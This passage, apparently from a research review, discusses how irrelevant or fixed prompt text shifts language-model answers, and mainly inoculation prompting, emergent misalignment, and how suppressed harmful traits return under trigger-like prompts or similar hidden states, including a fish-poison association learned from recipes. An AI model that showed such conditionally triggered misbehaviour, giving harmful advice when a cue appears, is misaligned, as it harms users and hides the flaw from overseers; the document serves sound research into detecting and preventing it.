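| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

Chance alone would produce some instability. If a model gets a question right half the time, its accuracy on two sets of 20 answers will differ by about 13 percentage points on average. The researchers therefore estimated this noise from answers to the prompts without added text and subtracted it. They describe this as a correction, not an unbiased estimate.

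The models also ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. When GPT-4.1 wrote out its reasoning on MMLU-Pro, instability fell from 4.3 to 1.3 per cent and worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4 per cent. So the table probably overstates the problem for models that reason at length, though reasoning didn't remove it.

It is hard to predict which questions will flip. The changes on MMLU-Pro had an average correlation of 0.00 between models, so when one model started getting a question wrong, another was no more likely to do the same. Answers changed somewhat more on questions where a model was already uncertain, but in either direction. Random web pages and unrelated earlier questions with their answers also caused flips, and as few as ten tokens of pseudo-words had some effect.

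In the three-feature model, gradient descent removes the influence of a feature that varies independently of the label. Training may not teach language models to ignore irrelevant text in the same way, because in ordinary writing the earlier text usually helps to predict what follows. The evidence from training fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. In checkpoints of the open model OLMo 3 7B, instability rose during pretraining as accuracy improved, and rose again when the developers trained the model on example conversations. Training on irrelevant passages can help. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yoran and colleagues, which found that such passages harm models that answer from retrieved documents unless the models have been trained to handle them.

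### A push towards "no"

Irrelevant text can also push answers in one direction. In *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked four models yes-or-no questions about pictures, then added an unrelated encyclopedia passage. Between 2.3 and 20.5 per cent of the answers changed, depending on the model and benchmark, and in most cases the share of "yes" answers fell.

They describe the change through the margin m = ln P(yes) − ln P(no), which is positive when the model favours "yes". If m₀ is the margin without the passage, the margin with it is roughly

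m ≈ am₀ + b

For LLaVA-1.5-7B on questions about which objects a picture contains, a was 0.55 and b was −1.05. An original margin m₀ of 1 becomes −0.5, so the answer flips to "no". The answer stays "yes" only if m₀ is above 1.9, meaning the model originally gave "yes" nearly seven times the probability of "no". As this predicts, flips were most common among answers with small margins.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the passage takes up part of the model's attention, which is how it weighs different parts of its input. This shrinks the influence of the picture and question by the factor a, while the passage contributes b. Their derivation relies on approximations, but it explains why one straight line fits many questions.

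Introducing the passage as a caption "possibly related to the image" had a much larger effect in some cases. For Qwen2-VL-7B on one benchmark, the share of changed answers rose from 4.3 to 42.0 per cent. Such changes are partly reasonable, because a caption that may belong to a picture and doesn't mention a dog gives some reason to doubt that the picture shows one. The four models are also small, with at most about 8 billion parameters.

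### A symbol that is always wrong

A prompt can also contain consistently misleading text. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, gave a Qwen3 model worked examples of addition in which a multiplication sign replaced every plus sign. With few examples, the output was highly sensitive to the sign. As the number of examples grew towards 50, this sensitivity fell and the model became more confident in the correct sum. When each example had a randomly chosen wrong sign, sensitivity grew.

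This is the reverse of the three-feature model, where variation teaches the network to ignore a feature. But here the weights don't change, and the model has to infer the task from the prompt. A constant wrong sign fits the simple rule that the sign means "add", while random signs give conflicting evidence about the task.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Text that stays constant throughout training can have a different effect, because the model may learn to show a behaviour only when that text is present. *Inoculation prompting* uses this effect when training examples teach an unwanted trait along with something useful. During training, developers add an instruction to show the trait, and they leave the instruction out when they use the model. The trait then appears less often than it would after training without the instruction.

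Two papers introduced the method under the same name in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, half of them in Spanish and half in French. The model then answered general questions in Spanish about 60 per cent of the time and in French about 40 per cent. Next, they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish examples only. Tested without that instruction, the resulting model reliably answered in French and never in Spanish.

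The method was less precise when both traits occurred in the same answers. After training on answers in capitalised Spanish, with the instruction to speak Spanish, GPT-4.1 almost never used Spanish but also capitalised less.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on a shortcut. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a score of 3 or 4, and the others always had 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this pattern, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly. During training, they added an instruction to give higher scores to reviews that mentioned ambiance.

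Across at least ten runs, the best of six such instructions recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Even the worst did substantially better than ordinary training followed by a corrective instruction at test time. Instructions that named an unrelated concept, such as shoe size, worked much less well, so a difference between training and test prompts can't alone explain the result.

Tan and colleagues think that the instruction makes the trait less surprising to the model, which reduces the pressure to change its behaviour in general. Wichers and colleagues hypothesise that the model doesn't learn to show the trait unprompted because the training prompts explicitly ask for it. They expected an instruction to work better if it elicited the trait more strongly before training. In four tests, they found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between how strongly instructions elicited the trait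 and how well they worked.

In a comment on the post *Inoculation prompting*, a project member gives a revised explanation in which the instruction makes the model behave *worse* than the training examples, so training on them creates no pressure to strengthen the trait.

### Two ways to get the same result

The three-feature model's treatment of a constant feature roughly illustrates how this could work. Let B be the trained model's general tendency to show the trait, and K the additional tendency when the instruction is present. If every training example contains the instruction, fitting the training data requires only that K + B = 1.

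Suppose that B starts at 0 and K at K₀, the strength with which the instruction already elicits the trait. If the instruction has scale s, its availability as a cue, K changes s² times as fast as B. Training then ends at

B = (1 − K₀)/(1 + s²)

and B is the tendency that remains when the instruction is absent.

| Text in every training example | K₀ | s | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.00 |
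| No initial effect, ordinary availability | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Strong initial effect, ordinary availability | 0.8 | 1 | 0.10 |
| No initial effect, high availability | 0 | 3 | 0.10 |

An instruction can lower B in two ways. If K₀ is high, little error remains, so there is less pressure to change. If s is high, the model learns to treat the instruction as a cue for the trait. Either can leave a tendency of 0.10, so we can't tell which has happened from a low rate of the trait without the instruction. If K₀ exceeds 1, B becomes negative, which matches the project member's revised explanation.

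### When the trait returns

Developers need to know which mechanism is at work, because a learned cue might appear by accident in someone's prompt. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) examines this risk in *emergent misalignment*, in which training on narrow harmful examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Inoculation prompting stopped the bad behaviour on standard test questions, but the behaviour returned when the prompt contained the training instruction. It also returned with harmless prompts of a similar form, even some with the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own answers and including written-out reasoning each reduced the problem, but neither eliminated it.

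A model can learn such a condition even without an instruction. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which the 20 per cent that contained fish also contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. None of the model's answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent were when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The model had extended the link between fish and poison to questions unrelated to recipes.

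The wording of a prompt doesn't fully predict whether the trait will return. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, examined the hidden states of two Qwen2.5 models instead. They trained the models on bad medical, financial, legal, security and sports advice, with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The smaller model then gave misaligned answers 1.2 per cent of the time without any instruction and 48.1 per cent of the time with the training instruction.

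They then tried many other prompts and recorded the model's activations at the last token before its answer. For each prompt, they measured how closely these activations matched the average from the inoculated training examples. The closer the match, the more often the trait returned, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger one. Text similarity had lower correlations, at 0.67 and 0.51. In a second experiment, where the suppressed trait was writing in capitals, the correlations were about 0.9 for activation similarity and slightly negative for text similarity.

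This comparison somewhat favours the activations, because the researchers searched for the layer with the best correlation. Some prompts also asked directly for bad advice, which might produce misaligned answers even in a model that was never trained on harmful examples. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that their correlational results don't show that the similarity causes the trait to return.

Suppressing a trait also doesn't guarantee that the model learns the right behaviour. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested models on maths questions in which the user makes a false claim, and found that inoculated models rarely both rejected the claim and gave the correct answer.

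### Learned cue or reduced pressure?

Several experiments suggest that the instruction is more than a learned cue. If it were only a cue, any fixed text that is equally easy to detect should work about as well. Tan and colleagues tried a placebo that closely resembled an effective instruction but didn't mention errors in the code, and it failed to prevent emergent misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* also found that instructions asking for the trait worked better than placebos. The strongest instructions reduced emergent misalignment from about 7 per cent to 0.2 or 0.3 per cent. Some of this protection remained even when the instruction was present at test time, which a pure cue wouldn't explain.

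The model can also learn the instruction's meaning beforehand. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a word for a special mode and trained a model on documents in which AI systems misbehave only in that mode. They then trained it on risky advice, with prompts stating that the mode was active. When tested without those prompts, the model gave risky advice 21 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for a model that was also trained on the risky advice but hadn't been trained on the documents. Using the prompts without the documents didn't reduce misalignment. Ordinary inoculation prompting worked better than the new method, which didn't work reliably in a smaller model or a larger one.

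Other results support the cue explanation. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, repeated or extended seven earlier set-ups and added fixed but irrelevant sentences, such as a fact about Venus. In some set-ups, these sentences partly or fully suppressed the traits they accompanied, including desirable ones. Even using one standard system prompt in training and another in testing reduced emergent misalignment. But in the experiment with capitalised Spanish, irrelevant sentences made both traits generalise better. Each data point came from a single run, so some of these differences may be noise.

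Riché and Warncke also replaced the single instruction with thousands of rephrasings, which makes any particular wording a poor cue. This usually restored the wanted trait but brought back some of the unwanted one. With insecure code, rephrasing removed the benefit entirely. They conclude that a learned cue accounts for part of the effect in at least some set-ups, but can't determine how much.

The link with elicitation has exceptions too. In one experiment by Wichers and colleagues, instructions to cheat on coding tasks had no effect on the untrained Qwen 2 base model, but they still reduced cheating after training, and did so more than unrelated instructions. In the rough model, this corresponds to a K₀ of 0 and a high s. The instruction's meaning may have made it easier for the model to associate it with cheating, even though the model didn't yet follow it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026)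 likewise reports that instructions often failed to elicit misalignment before training, possibly because the models refused.

Both mechanisms probably contribute, in proportions that depend on the model, the trait and the instruction. To separate them, researchers could choose instructions that elicit the trait strongly, weakly or not at all before training, then train with each one in a fixed wording and in many rephrasings. If reduced pressure is responsible, instructions that elicit the trait more strongly before training should suppress it more, even when rephrased, and they should elicit it only slightly more after training than before. If the model has learned a cue, the instruction should elicit the trait much more strongly after training, and similar prompts should also elicit it more.

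Rephrasing the instruction can rule out only a dependence on its wording, because the model could still learn its meaning as a condition for showing the trait. A more direct test would shift the activations for a neutral prompt towards those from the inoculated training examples. If the trait then appeared in the inoculated model but not in the original, the inoculated model would have learned to rely on the internal state that the instruction produces.

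Training data can also narrow the condition. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) keeps the instruction on examples that show the unwanted trait, and gives clean examples either unrelated statements or requests for the opposite behaviour. This narrowed the range of prompts that triggered the trait. The result fits the rough model, where gradient descent can't separate K from B if the instruction is always present. When the prompts vary with the behaviour, the data show which text accompanies the trait.
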